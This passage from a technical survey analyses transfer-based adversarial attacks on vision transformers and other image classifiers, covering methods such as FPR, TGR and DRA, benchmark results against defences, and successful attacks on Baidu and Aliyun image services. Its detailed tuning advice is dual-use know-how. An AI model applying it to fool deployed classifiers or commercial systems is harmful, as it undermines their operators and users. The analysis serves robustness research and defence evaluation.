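Researchers designed most of the refinements in the earlier sections for convolutional networks, but others are specific to vision transformers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these, Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR). Earlier methods for transformers changed only the gradient, whereas FPR changes the features that the surrogate computes while making its prediction. Ren and colleagues tested FPR against five defences and combined it with four other attacks, but tested the combinations only against undefended networks.

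### Tokens and attention maps

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes it. An image 224 pixels square with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Many transformers add one more, the class token, which gathers the information used to choose the label. The tokens pass through a series of blocks. ViT-B, the main surrogate in this section, has 12. Each block has an attention part, which combines information across tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

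The attention part multiplies the tokens by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V. From the first two it computes the attention map:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √D)

D is the length of each query, and the softmax turns every row into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is AV, so each token becomes a weighted average of all the tokens' values. For example, if a row has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two patches, the new token is 0.7 times the first patch's value plus 0.3 times the second's. A perturbation can therefore change the output by changing the values or the weights.

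### Refining only the backward pass

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces Pay No Attention (PNA), which splits the gradient of AV into a part that passes through V and a part that passes through A, and sets the second part to zero. The attack then treats the attention weights A as constants. Wei and colleagues argue that these weights are highly specific to each model.

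They combined PNA with two other changes. PatchOut includes the perturbation in only 130 randomly chosen patches of the surrogate's input at each step, which makes it an input transformation, like Diverse Inputs (DI). The other adds a loss term that rewards perturbations of greater Euclidean length. The table gives average success rates for the plain iterative attack from ViT-B, at a budget of 16. The hardened networks are three Inception networks with ensemble adversarial training.

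| Changes to the attack | Other transformers (%) | Undefended convolutional networks (%) | Hardened convolutional networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| Length term | 37.8 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| PatchOut and length term | 48.8 | 24.6 | 14.7 |
| PNA and length term | 49.7 | 22.4 | 13.5 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

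On the hardened networks, the gains from the three changes applied separately add up to 11.5 points, but applying them together gains 18.4. PNA adds 5.5 points by itself and 9.2 on top of the other two. On the other transformers, the separate gains add up to slightly more than the joint gain. The stack of DIM, TIM and SIM showed the same contrast between undefended and hardened targets.

On the hardened networks, however, momentum alone (MI-FGSM) did almost as well as the full attack, averaging 21.5% against 22.4% over four transformer surrogates. Wei and colleagues report 30.1% for the two combined. They describe that test as using only ViT-B, but the momentum score they print beside it is the four-surrogate average, so the exact gain from combining the attacks is uncertain.

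Their tests also include Translation Invariance (TI), which blurs the gradient. With transformer surrogates, TI did worse than the plain iterative attack on other transformers (20.9% compared with 26.2%) but nearly three times as well on the hardened networks (17.8% compared with 6.2%). Wei and colleagues concluded that TI does not suit transformers, since it relies on a property of convolutional networks. But it evidently still helps against hardened convolutional networks.

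*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) introduces Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), which adjusts the gradients of individual tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues believe that tokens with extreme gradients reflect unstable features peculiar to the surrogate. TGR therefore sets the largest and smallest token gradients in each channel to zero. Each entry in the attention map links two tokens, so there TGR sets to zero the gradients in the whole row and column of an extreme entry. It also multiplies the gradients by a fixed factor (0.25 for attention maps and MLPs, 0.75 for queries, keys and values), similar to the decay factor in the Skip Gradient Method (SGM).

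Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that removing "mild" gradients always helped transfer more than removing extreme ones. Their method, GNS, computes the average absolute gradient in each channel, and then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those averages. In every channel whose average lies below μ + σ, it multiplies each gradient g by

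tanh(|(g − μ) / σ|)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a gradient of 1.1 shrinks to about 0.22, while a gradient of 3 hardly changes. Oddly, a gradient of −1.1 hardly changes either, because μ is the mean of absolute values but g keeps its sign.

In tests by Ren and colleagues, GNS slightly outperformed TGR with two surrogates and did worse with the other two. The two methods are based on opposite explanations of which gradients are harmful but perform about equally well, so the success of either is weak evidence for its explanation. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* proposes another method, adaptive token tuning (ATT), which sets its scaling factors according to how much the gradient varies in each layer.

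### Stacking these refinements on hardened targets

Zhang and colleagues tested a refinement (TGR) and ordinary momentum on hardened targets, each with and without an input transformation (PatchOut). The averages below cover two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The averages without PatchOut are calculated from the published figures.

| Surrogate | Momentum (%) | Momentum + PatchOut (%) | TGR (%) | TGR + PatchOut (%) |
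|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 19.5 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| PiT-B | 17.1 | 17.5 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| CaiT-S | 27.2 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| Visformer-S | 20.5 | 23.4 | 30.6 | 33.5 |

PatchOut added 2 to 4 points to TGR, at least as much as it added to momentum, and TGR added 10 to 24 points to PatchOut, so neither made the other redundant. The comparison is fair in terms of computation because every attack in the table uses one gradient per step. But PatchOut is a weak transformation, so TGR had plenty of room to improve on it.

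Zhu and colleagues used stronger transformations. They paired GNS with High-Frequency Adaptation (HFA), which adds noise to the image, multiplies its frequencies by random factors, and weakens the low frequencies. At each step, HFA averages the gradients from 20 copies transformed this way. One of their baselines was SSA, an older frequency transformation that does not modify the surrogate. These averages for the same three kinds of hardened network are calculated from their figures.

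| Surrogate | TGR (%) | SSA (%) | GNS + HFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.8 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| PiT-B | 47.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| CaiT-S | 44.8 | 67.8 | 70.8 |
| Visformer-S | 37.6 | 68.4 | 85.1 |

SSA beat TGR with every surrogate, although TGR did better on most undefended transformers. With ViT-B, SSA also matched the combination of GNS and HFA. A refinement that looks strong compared with momentum may therefore add little to a good transformation, depending on the surrogate. GNS looks better in an ablation with ViT-B that covers all 15 targets, most of them undefended and one the surrogate itself. GNS alone averaged 62.5%, HFA alone 62.4% and the two together 73.2%, compared with 42.2% without either.

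### How FPR reweights the attention maps

Ren and colleagues began by dropping whole attention blocks from the surrogate at random. Dropping a few improved transfer and dropping many harmed it, which suggested to them that some attention maps are redundant and lead the attack to overfit. FPR's first part, Attention Map Diversification (AMD), disturbs these maps without removing them. It multiplies every entry of the finished map by a random number and applies the softmax again:

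A′ = softmax(A ⊙ M), with every entry of M drawn evenly from 1 − d to 1 + d

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For ViT-B, d is 25, so the multipliers range from −24 to 26, and nearly half of them are negative. A row with only four tokens shows the effect.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Random multiplier | 12 | −8 | 20 | 3 |
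| Product | 8.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| New weight | 0.999 | 0.00005 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |

The derivative of a softmax output w with respect to its own input is w(1 − w), which peaks at 0.25 when w is 0.5 and falls towards zero as w approaches 0 or 1. For token 1 it is about 0.001. The input was 12 times the original weight, so the chain rule multiplies this derivative by 12, giving about 0.0125. The unaltered network has no second softmax, so the corresponding factor is 1. With the second softmax, only about an eightieth of the gradient through this weight remains.

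The forward pass changes just as sharply. With multipliers of −10 for token 1 and 15 for token 2, about 82% of the attention would move to token 2. Each step of the attack therefore runs on a surrogate that attends to different parts of the image, which Ren and colleagues regard as simulating unknown models.

Rows that spread attention widely change less. If attention is spread evenly over 197 tokens, each weight is about 0.005 and the products all lie between −0.12 and 0.13, so the new row is still nearly even. The random numbers therefore mostly redirect rows that concentrate on a few tokens. The gradient shrinks in the even rows too, because w(1 − w) is only about 0.005 there.

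PNA deliberately removes the gradient through the attention map, whereas AMD shrinks it as a side effect. To test how much this matters, Ren and colleagues applied each refinement to the same five blocks of ViT-B and averaged the gradient entries at the attention maps. AMD reduced the average to about a twentieth of its value under MI-FGSM. PNA, TGR and GNS reduced it to zero or almost zero, yet they scored only 60.6% to 63.2%, compared with 80.3% for AMD, so shrinking the gradient is evidently not AMD's main benefit. However, the comparison favours AMD, because these five blocks suit it, while TGR and GNS do much better when applied to every block.

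### How FPR averages the tokens over time

The second part, Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), applies the idea of momentum to features. Let Eₜ be the tokens that an attention part or MLP outputs at step t of the attack. MTE replaces them with

Êₜ = η · Êₜ₋₁ + s · Eₜ

where s is 0.8 and η is 0.3 for ViT-B. The current tokens enter with a weight of 0.8, those from the previous step with 0.24, and those from the step before with 0.072. If the tokens stopped changing, Ê would settle at 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14 times their value. Ren and colleagues reason that the image follows an inaccurate path during the attack, so the surrogate's features contain errors at every step, and averaging over several steps should reduce them.

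MTE may also work for a simpler reason. If the tokens from earlier steps are treated as constants, the factor s shrinks the gradient through every attention part and MLP, much as in SGM. Setting η to 0 removes the averaging and leaves only this effect. Ren and colleagues varied η from 0 to 1.5 and chose 0.2 or 0.3 as the best value for each surrogate, which suggests the averaging helps too.

AMD and MTE each work well alone. With ViT-B as the surrogate, MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 51.6% on six other transformers and 50.2% on six convolutional networks. AMD raised these figures to 82.1% and 78.4%, MTE to 78.4% and 79.6%, and the full method to 84.7% and 83.8%. Combining the two adds 3 to 4 points over the better one, although either alone adds about 30 to the baseline. They therefore mostly fix the same problem, even though they change different things.

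### FPR against undefended networks

Ren and colleagues tested FPR with four surrogates, using 1,000 ImageNet images, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows the average success rate on up to 13 transformers and convolutional networks, excluding the surrogate. Every attack uses momentum.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM (%) | PNA-PatchOut (%) | TGR (%) | GNS (%) | FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
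| ViT-B | 50.9 | 68.8 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| CaiT-S | 60.3 | 64.4 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| PiT-T | 54.2 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 72.9 |
| DeiT-B | 72.2 | 76.4 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 90.2 |

FPR came first with every surrogate, by 3 to 7 points. (The paper's text gives 84.3% as FPR's average on six convolutional networks. Its own table shows that this is the average over 12 targets, six of each kind, and that the convolutional average is 83.8%.)

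Part of this lead may come from tuning. Ren and colleagues chose four settings for each surrogate, including which blocks AMD changes, while the rival methods kept their default settings. The choice of blocks matters a lot. When AMD used five random blocks of ViT-B, FPR's averages fell to 67.7% on transformers and 70.7% on convolutional networks, well below TGR's 77.6% and 76.2%. AMD alone, applied to all 12 blocks, did worse than no refinement. Ren and colleagues measured these settings' effect on the target networks themselves, which a real attacker could not do. They suggest starting with the first block, changing every third to fifth block after it, and then trying neighbouring blocks. An attacker could do this using other models as test targets, but would probably lose some of FPR's lead.

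They also tested the attacks on two commercial services, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun, using 50 images that the services had classified correctly. FPR fooled Baidu on 86% of them and Aliyun on 80%, while TGR fooled each on 78%. The differences are four images on Baidu and one on Aliyun, so they don't establish that FPR is better. But all three refinements tested (FPR, TGR and GNS) fooled each service on at least 74% of the images, even though the attacker knew nothing about the services' models.

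### FPR against defences

The five defences are an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the HGD denoiser in front of Inception v3, and three filters or purifiers (NRP, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction), each placed in front of all 13 undefended networks. These are the results with ViT-B as the surrogate.

| Attack | Adversarial training (%) | HGD (%) | NRP (%) | JPEG compression (%) | Bit-depth reduction (%) |
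|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 43.9 | 29.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| PNA-PatchOut | 45.6 | 47.5 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| TGR | 49.7 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 82.0 |
| GNS | 49.2 | 54.8 | 61.3 | 77.9 | 82.3 |
| FPR | 50.7 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 88.4 |
| Gain of FPR over MI-FGSM (points) | 6.8 | 31.6 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

FPR raises the success rate by 27 to 32 points against four defences but by only 7 against adversarial training. Judging how much the filters protect requires the success rates on the same 13 networks without a filter. Ren and colleagues include the surrogate in their filtered averages but not in their undefended ones. An attack nearly always fools its own surrogate, so leaving it out lowers the undefended averages. The "no filter" column below therefore includes the surrogate whenever it is one of the 13.

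| Surrogate and attack | No filter (%) | JPEG compression (%) | Bit-depth reduction (%) | NRP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MI-FGSM | 54.4 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 42.1 |
| ViT-B, FPR | 85.4 | 84.5 | 88.4 | 69.2 |
| CaiT-S, MI-FGSM | 63.3 | 64.1 | 66.9 | 46.2 |
| CaiT-S, FPR | 89.0 | 86.2 | 90.4 | 70.8 |
| PiT-T, MI-FGSM | 54.2 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 42.0 |
| PiT-T, FPR | 72.9 | 73.2 | 77.4 | 56.1 |
| DeiT-B, MI-FGSM | 72.2 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 52.2 |
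| DeiT-B, FPR | 90.2 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 71.3 |

JPEG compression lowers the success rate by at most about 3 points and sometimes raises it. Bit-depth reduction raises it in all eight rows, probably because the coarser colours themselves cause some mistakes. FPR's gains against these two filters therefore mostly repeat its gains on undefended networks and provide little evidence of how it performs against defences. The same is true of the PiT-T and DeiT-B rows, which are the cleanest test because neither surrogate is among the 13 targets.

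NRP lowers every score by 12 to 20 points, but FPR still succeeds on 56% to 71% of images. NRP barely changes the ranking of the attacks, unlike in the comparison of 23 attacks, where most refinements did worse against NRP than plain PGD. But momentum also did worse than PGD in that comparison, and Ren and colleagues did not test an attack without momentum.

Ren and colleagues give no score on Inception v3 without HGD, but Zhang and colleagues attacked the undefended network from ViT-B with the same budget and number of steps. MI-FGSM scored 31.7% and TGR 47.5%, close to the 29.8% and 50.8% that Ren and colleagues measured with HGD in place. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images, but it suggests that HGD gave little protection against examples crafted on ViT-B. This may be because its developers trained it on perturbations crafted on convolutional networks.

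The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is the hardest of the five to interpret. Its scores ranged only from 43.9% to 51.4% across all four surrogates and all five attacks. Much of each score is probably error on unaltered images, which Ren and colleagues don't report. If that error rate is 36%, as it is for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Naseer and colleagues cite, MI-FGSM raises it by 7.9 points and FPR by 14.7. FPR then does nearly twice the damage but is still a weak attack on this target. FPR leads TGR by only 1 point with ViT-B and not at all with DeiT-B, which is too little to separate the two methods on 1,000 images.

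It is also unclear what kind of adversarial training this network had. Ren and colleagues cite the paper on ensemble adversarial training, but the narrow range of scores looks more like that of the PGD-trained classifiers in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, which adversarial examples from ordinary surrogates hardly affected. FPR also starts from an ordinary surrogate, and the study did not test whether it would do better with an adversarially trained transformer.

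### FPR combined with other attacks

Ren and colleagues combined FPR with two input transformations and two methods that correct the gradient.

The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA) splits the image into blocks and gives each block its own random transformation. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) proposed it after finding that transformations that improve transferability more often produce more varied images. Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) also splits the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. According to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023), different networks attend to different regions of the same image, and BSR makes the attack less dependent on the regions the surrogate attends to.

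The Variance Tuning Method (VTM), called Variance Tuning in an earlier section, keeps the image's layout intact. It corrects the current gradient with gradients from points near the previous image, as described in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021). The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA), described by Zhu, Ren and colleagues in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (2023), also samples nearby images, but steadies the step using how strongly their gradients agree with the current one.

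All four attacks averaged gradients over five copies of the image at each step. The surrogate was ViT-B, and the targets were the six other transformers and the six convolutional networks, all undefended. The first row comes from Ren and colleagues' separate test of FPR's parts and gives FPR's results with momentum and a single copy of the image.

| Attack | Transformers, without FPR (%) | Transformers, with FPR (%) | Convolutional networks, without FPR (%) | Convolutional networks, with FPR (%) |
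|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 | 84.7 | 50.2 | 83.8 |
| SIA | 73.4 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 90.4 |
| BSR | 69.4 | 84.8 | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| VTM | 63.1 | 84.0 | 57.3 | 81.7 |
| GRA | 73.6 | 86.1 | 68.3 | 85.3 |

FPR clearly improves the other attacks when combined with them. It raises SIA's score by 13 points on transformers and 21 on convolutional networks, and BSR's by 15 and 23. The scores with and without FPR use the same number of copies, so extra computation doesn't explain the gains. These results are among the best evidence that a refined surrogate improves a strong, recent input transformation.

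The other attacks add much less to FPR. VTM made FPR slightly worse on both kinds of target, despite using five times as many copies. FPR reached 83.8% with ordinary momentum and 81.7% with VTM. Ren and colleagues cite VTM's rise from 57.3% to 81.7% when combined with FPR as a sign that the methods complement each other, but this shows only that FPR improves VTM. GRA added about 1.5 points to FPR. SIA added 6.6 points and BSR 6.1 on convolutional networks, but only 1.9 and 0.1 on transformers.

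This difference between the two pairs of methods makes sense if VTM and GRA steady the gradient in much the same way as FPR. SIA and BSR rearrange or distort parts of the image, which neither AMD nor MTE can reproduce. The larger gains from SIA and BSR on convolutional networks fit the earlier results for LGV, which also gained most from DI when the target's architecture differed from the surrogate's.

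Even the 6 points from SIA and BSR may partly reflect extra computation. FPR draws new random multipliers for every forward pass, so five identical copies of an image would give five different gradients, and averaging them might help by itself. SIA + FPR should therefore be compared with FPR using five random draws per step, but Ren and colleagues did not report results for that.

Neither the paper nor its appendix tests any of these combinations against a defence. HGD and NRP would have been good targets, because FPR alone failed on 39% and 31% of images against them, compared with 16% on undefended convolutional networks. Combining attacks could help more against defences than in this test, since SIM improved the Backward Propagation Attack mainly on hardened targets.

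## The 2026 benchmark of more than one hundred attacks

Most of the results so far come from researchers who compared their own attack with rival attacks they ran themselves. Wang and colleagues instead tested more than one hundred published attacks in one framework, including many of the refinements in the earlier sections. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 16, and ten steps of size 1.6 for untargeted attacks. They ran refinements and input transformations with momentum unless the method had its own update rule.

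The eight undefended networks are four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The five defences are an adversarially trained classifier, HGD, randomized smoothing, NRP and DiffPure.

### What refinement adds to momentum

The table below shows how often MI-FGSM succeeded with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and how many percentage points each refinement added. SGM is the Skip Gradient Method, BPA is the Backward Propagation Attack and DRA is the Distribution-Relevant Attack. The next subsections explain model alignment and Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT). The row for undefended networks is an average calculated from the published figures, excluding ResNet-50.

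| Target | MI-FGSM (%) | SGM | BPA | Model alignment | AWT | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven undefended networks | 34.3 | +12.9 | +38.3 | +38.4 | +46.6 | +54.0 |
| HGD | 17.9 | +7.4 | +58.4 | +63.0 | +59.5 | +75.3 |
| NRP | 58.5 | +5.8 | +18.4 | +14.2 | +22.0 | +27.9 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | +1.7 | +16.1 | +9.7 | +35.9 | +62.0 |
| Randomized smoothing | 27.4 | +1.2 | +5.8 | +6.9 | +17.5 | +58.3 |
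| Adversarial training | 40.6 | +0.7 | +3.3 | +3.5 | +9.9 | +30.2 |

A large gain on undefended networks is a poor predictor of the gain on the strongest defences. BPA adds 38 percentage points on undefended networks but only 3 on the adversarially trained classifier. SGM's gain of 0.7 points on that classifier is seven images out of 1,000, which could easily be due to chance.

Older results in *TransferAttack*, the same group's code repository, show equally small gains with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a different set of images. MI-FGSM scored 33.1% against adversarial training, SGM 34.9% and BPA 35.2%.

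HGD offers almost no protection against adversarial examples from refined surrogates. BPA fooled HGD on 76.3% of images, slightly more than its average of 72.6% on the undefended networks.

The benchmark's NRP results contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that most refinements did worse than the plain iterative attack. In the benchmark, for example, the Dark Surrogate Model (DSM) scored 71.6% against NRP, while the plain attack scored 42.3%. The two studies differ in the number of steps, the use of momentum and perhaps the classifier behind the purifier, so NRP's apparent resistance to refinement may depend on details of the setup.

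Newer refinements aren't necessarily better. The Alignment Network Attack, published in 2025, makes the surrogate focus on critical regions of the image. It averaged 38.2% over all 13 models, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM, which dates from 2017.

### Correcting for mistakes on clean images

The benchmark's success rates include images that a defended model would have misclassified anyway. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the *TransferAttack* repository reports the error rates on clean images. For the repository's older tests, the group chose images that all or most of its models classified correctly. Yet every attack scored at least 29% against adversarial training, even those that fooled HGD on fewer than 10% of images. The selection evidently did not remove the images that the adversarially trained classifier already misclassified.

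The lowest attack scores give a rough upper limit on the missing clean error rates, because an attack can score below the clean error rate only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes, which rarely happens except against purifiers. In the 2026 tests, the lowest score against adversarial training was 38.4%, by a trained generator. The plain iterative attack scored 26.2% against randomized smoothing and 8.7% against DiffPure, at or near the lowest score for each defence.

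If those figures are the clean error rates, the formula (S − E) / (1 − E) gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack made the model misclassify. If the true error rates are lower, the shares are higher.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | Adversarial training (%) | Randomized smoothing (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| SGM | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| BPA | 9 | 9 | 23 |
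| Model alignment | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| AWT | 20 | 25 | 44 |
| DRA | 53 | 81 | 73 |

The correction makes the most difference for adversarial training. MI-FGSM's raw score was 40.6%, but it probably turned a correct classification into a wrong one for only about one image in 25. DRA did so for at least half of the images that the classifier had got right.

Scores against HGD need almost no correction for clean error, because one attack scored only 1.4% against it. This method is unreliable for NRP, because several generators in Zhao and colleagues' tests scored below NRP's clean error rate.

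The adversarially trained classifier may be fairly weak. Wang and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget used in its training, but a clean error rate near 38% would be close to the 36% that Naseer and colleagues cite for a ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 2. If both were trained at the same budget, the attacks here used eight times the budget that the classifier was trained to resist. The leading defences that Djilani and colleagues tested would probably be harder to fool.

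### Model alignment

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its predictions closer to those of a "witness", another network that the attacker holds. For each training image, both networks produce a probability for every label. The alignment loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Fine-tuning changes only the surrogate's weights. The attacker can use several witnesses at once.

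Alignment is meant to make the surrogate extract features that other networks also extract. For example, the surrogate might assign 95% probability to "dog" because of a texture that only it relies on, while the witness splits its probability between "dog" and "wolf". Training can then reduce the loss by making the surrogate rely less on that texture, so an attack on the aligned surrogate is less likely to waste its perturbation budget on it.

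Like model alignment, DSM trains a surrogate on another network's probabilities, but it does so from scratch and with mixed images. Model alignment did better on undefended networks (an average of 72.6% compared with 63.7%) and against HGD (80.9% compared with 58.6%). It did slightly worse against adversarial training (44.1% compared with 45.0%). A witness model with ordinary training relies on the same fragile features as other ordinary networks, so aligning the surrogate with it may do little to help the surrogate learn robust features.

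### Adversarial Weight Tuning

Model alignment and DRA both need training images to tune the surrogate before the attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) object that an attacker may not have data resembling the target's training set. They also point out that such tuning smooths the loss only around clean images, whereas most steps of the attack operate on altered ones. Their method, Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT), therefore retunes the surrogate during the attack, using only the image under attack.

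Let θ be the surrogate's weights, x the original image and x′ₜ the altered image at step t. AWT computes the loss

L(θ) = J(x′ₜ, y; θ) + J(x, y; θ)

and then changes the weights in two moves:

θ̂ = θ + β · ∇L(θ)

θ ← θ − r · ∇L(θ̂)

The first line finds nearby weights θ̂ for which the loss is higher. The second takes the gradient at θ̂ and applies it to θ, with learning rate r, to lower the loss. Lowering the loss at the worst nearby point, not just at θ, favours weights in a flat region. The attack then changes the image as usual, and the cycle repeats. Once the image is finished, AWT restores the original weights.

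Because L includes the loss on the altered image, each cycle trains the surrogate to classify that image correctly before the attack changes it again. This amounts to brief adversarial training on a single image, which may help explain why AWT gains more than BPA or model alignment against robust targets.

Chen and colleagues justify flattening the loss over the weights by showing that flatness over the weights is related to flatness over the pixels. Across images, the sizes of the gradients with respect to the weights and the pixels had a correlation of 0.93. This supports a link between the two kinds of flatness, which the flatness explanation of LGV also depends on. However, the correlation shows only that images with steep losses in one space tend to have steep losses in the other, which does not establish that flattening the loss in one space flattens it in the other.

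AWT's lead over MI-FGSM overstates the benefit of tuning the weights, because AWT also samples several points around the image at every step and computes two gradients for each. It takes this procedure largely from PGN, the attack that penalises large gradients, so PGN is a fairer baseline.

| Target | PGN (%) | AWT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven undefended networks | 75.7 | 80.9 |
| HGD | 75.2 | 77.4 |
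| NRP | 78.0 | 80.5 |
| DiffPure | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Randomized smoothing | 42.3 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial training | 49.0 | 50.5 |

Measured this way, weight tuning improves the results in all six rows by 1.5 to 5 points, but AWT's gain on adversarial training falls from 9.9 points to 1.5. Chen and colleagues reported that AWT beat the best existing attacks by nearly 5 points on convolutional networks and 10 on transformers. In the benchmark, MEF, a more recent version of the search for flat regions, averaged 86.7% on the undefended networks without changing any weights, about 6 points more than AWT. AWT beat MEF by 3 to 5 points on adversarial training, randomized smoothing and DiffPure.

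### Why DRA stands out

DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient points away from natural images of the class. In tests by its developers, DRA's success fell quickly as the target's adversarial training became stronger, so the benchmark result was hard to predict. Five other methods in the benchmark (DSM, model alignment and three less successful ones) also train a surrogate in advance, but none gained more than 5 points over MI-FGSM against adversarial training, so extra training alone doesn't explain DRA's lead.

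Coarser perturbations may account for some of the lead against DiffPure and randomized smoothing, since random noise masks coarse perturbations less than fine ones. Translation Invariance (TIM) makes perturbations coarser by blurring the gradient. Adding it to MI-FGSM lowered the average on undefended networks from 34.3% to 31.1%, but raised the score against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3% and against randomized smoothing from 27.4% to 32.5%.

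Against adversarial training, however, TIM added only 1.1 points, while DRA added 30.2. DRA's gain there more likely comes from making the surrogate somewhat robust, as suggested earlier. DRA scored 75.3% against DiffPure and 70.8% against adversarial training, similar to the 69.4% and 62.0% that strong RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, scored in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Awad, Akrm and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested 36 models and also report that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable perturbations.

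DRA's surrogate can't be just another robust network, though, because strong RFA scored only 21.0% against NRP and did only moderately well on ordinary networks. DRA scored 86.4% against NRP and averaged 88.2% on the undefended networks. Its surrogate may have a favourable level of robustness, between that of an ordinary surrogate and a strongly robust one, as the mildly robust surrogates of Springer and colleagues did. Checking this would require running RFA at several training strengths on the same targets, but the benchmark does not include RFA.

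DRA needs several days of fine-tuning to gain its advantage, whereas BPA needs no training. An attacker who expects only filters or HGD would gain little from the fine-tuning, since BPA already defeats those defences.

### Refinements for transformers

Wang and colleagues also attacked from ViT, using refinements designed for transformers, among them Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) and Token Gradient Regularization (TGR).

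Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) resembles TGR, but it chooses a scaling factor for each layer to reduce variation in the gradient, whereas TGR's factors are fixed. It also weakens the gradient that passes through attention and leaves some patches of the perturbation out of each step. A mask based on the image's content guides the choice of patches, whereas PatchOut chooses them at random. ATT therefore combines a refinement with an input transformation.

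LL2S starts from the observation that a transformer does more computation than it needs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, argue that an attacker can disturb the redundant parts to vary the surrogate without ruining its predictions. Their method has five such operations:

- It makes attention sparser, so that each token draws on fewer others.
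- It permutes the attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention map.
- It adds tokens from the clean image to steady the features.
- It turns the MLPs into a "ghost" mixture of experts, meaning several variants of one layer in place of a single fixed one.
- It learns extra tokens that make the surrogate more robust.

An online learning procedure, which updates its choices as the attack proceeds, coordinates the operations.

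The averages in the first two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Target | TGR (%) | FPR (%) | ATT (%) | LL2S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | 68.9 | 73.1 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| Three other transformers | 68.5 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 85.8 |
| HGD | 47.1 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 70.7 |
| NRP | 58.0 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 75.2 |
| DiffPure | 34.0 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 57.4 |
| Randomized smoothing | 37.0 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 40.8 |
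| Adversarial training | 45.4 | 46.4 | 45.2 | 44.5 |

FPR's advantage over TGR is smaller in the benchmark than Ren and colleagues reported. Both studies used ViT-B as the surrogate. Ren and colleagues measured a lead of 7.6 points against NRP and 10.6 against HGD, whereas in the benchmark FPR leads by 5.0 points against NRP and ties with TGR against HGD. FPR trails TGR by 3.1 points against DiffPure, which Ren and colleagues did not test. That gap is 31 of 1,000 images, so it might disappear with a different set of the same size.

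In the tests by Ren and colleagues, FPR beat TGR on both convolutional networks and transformers when these were undefended. In the benchmark, FPR leads by 4 points on convolutional networks but trails by 4 on transformers. The choice of targets probably explains some of this difference. Ren and colleagues had tuned FPR on their own targets, and settings that suited their six transformers may suit PiT, Visformer and Swin less well.

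The two studies also set up the defences differently. The benchmark gives a single score for NRP rather than an average over 13 networks. Undefended networks with the same name may also have different weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the latest public weights for ResNets, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool. FPR fooled ResNet-50 on only 56.6% of images, but VGG-16 on 83.6%.

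LL2S scores far higher than the other three methods on undefended networks and against three of the defences, but it scores lowest against adversarial training, where all four methods are within 2 points of one another. Its lead of more than 20 points against DiffPure suggests that varying the surrogate's computation produces coarser or more general perturbations, but this variation evidently does not lead the attack to the features that a robust classifier uses.

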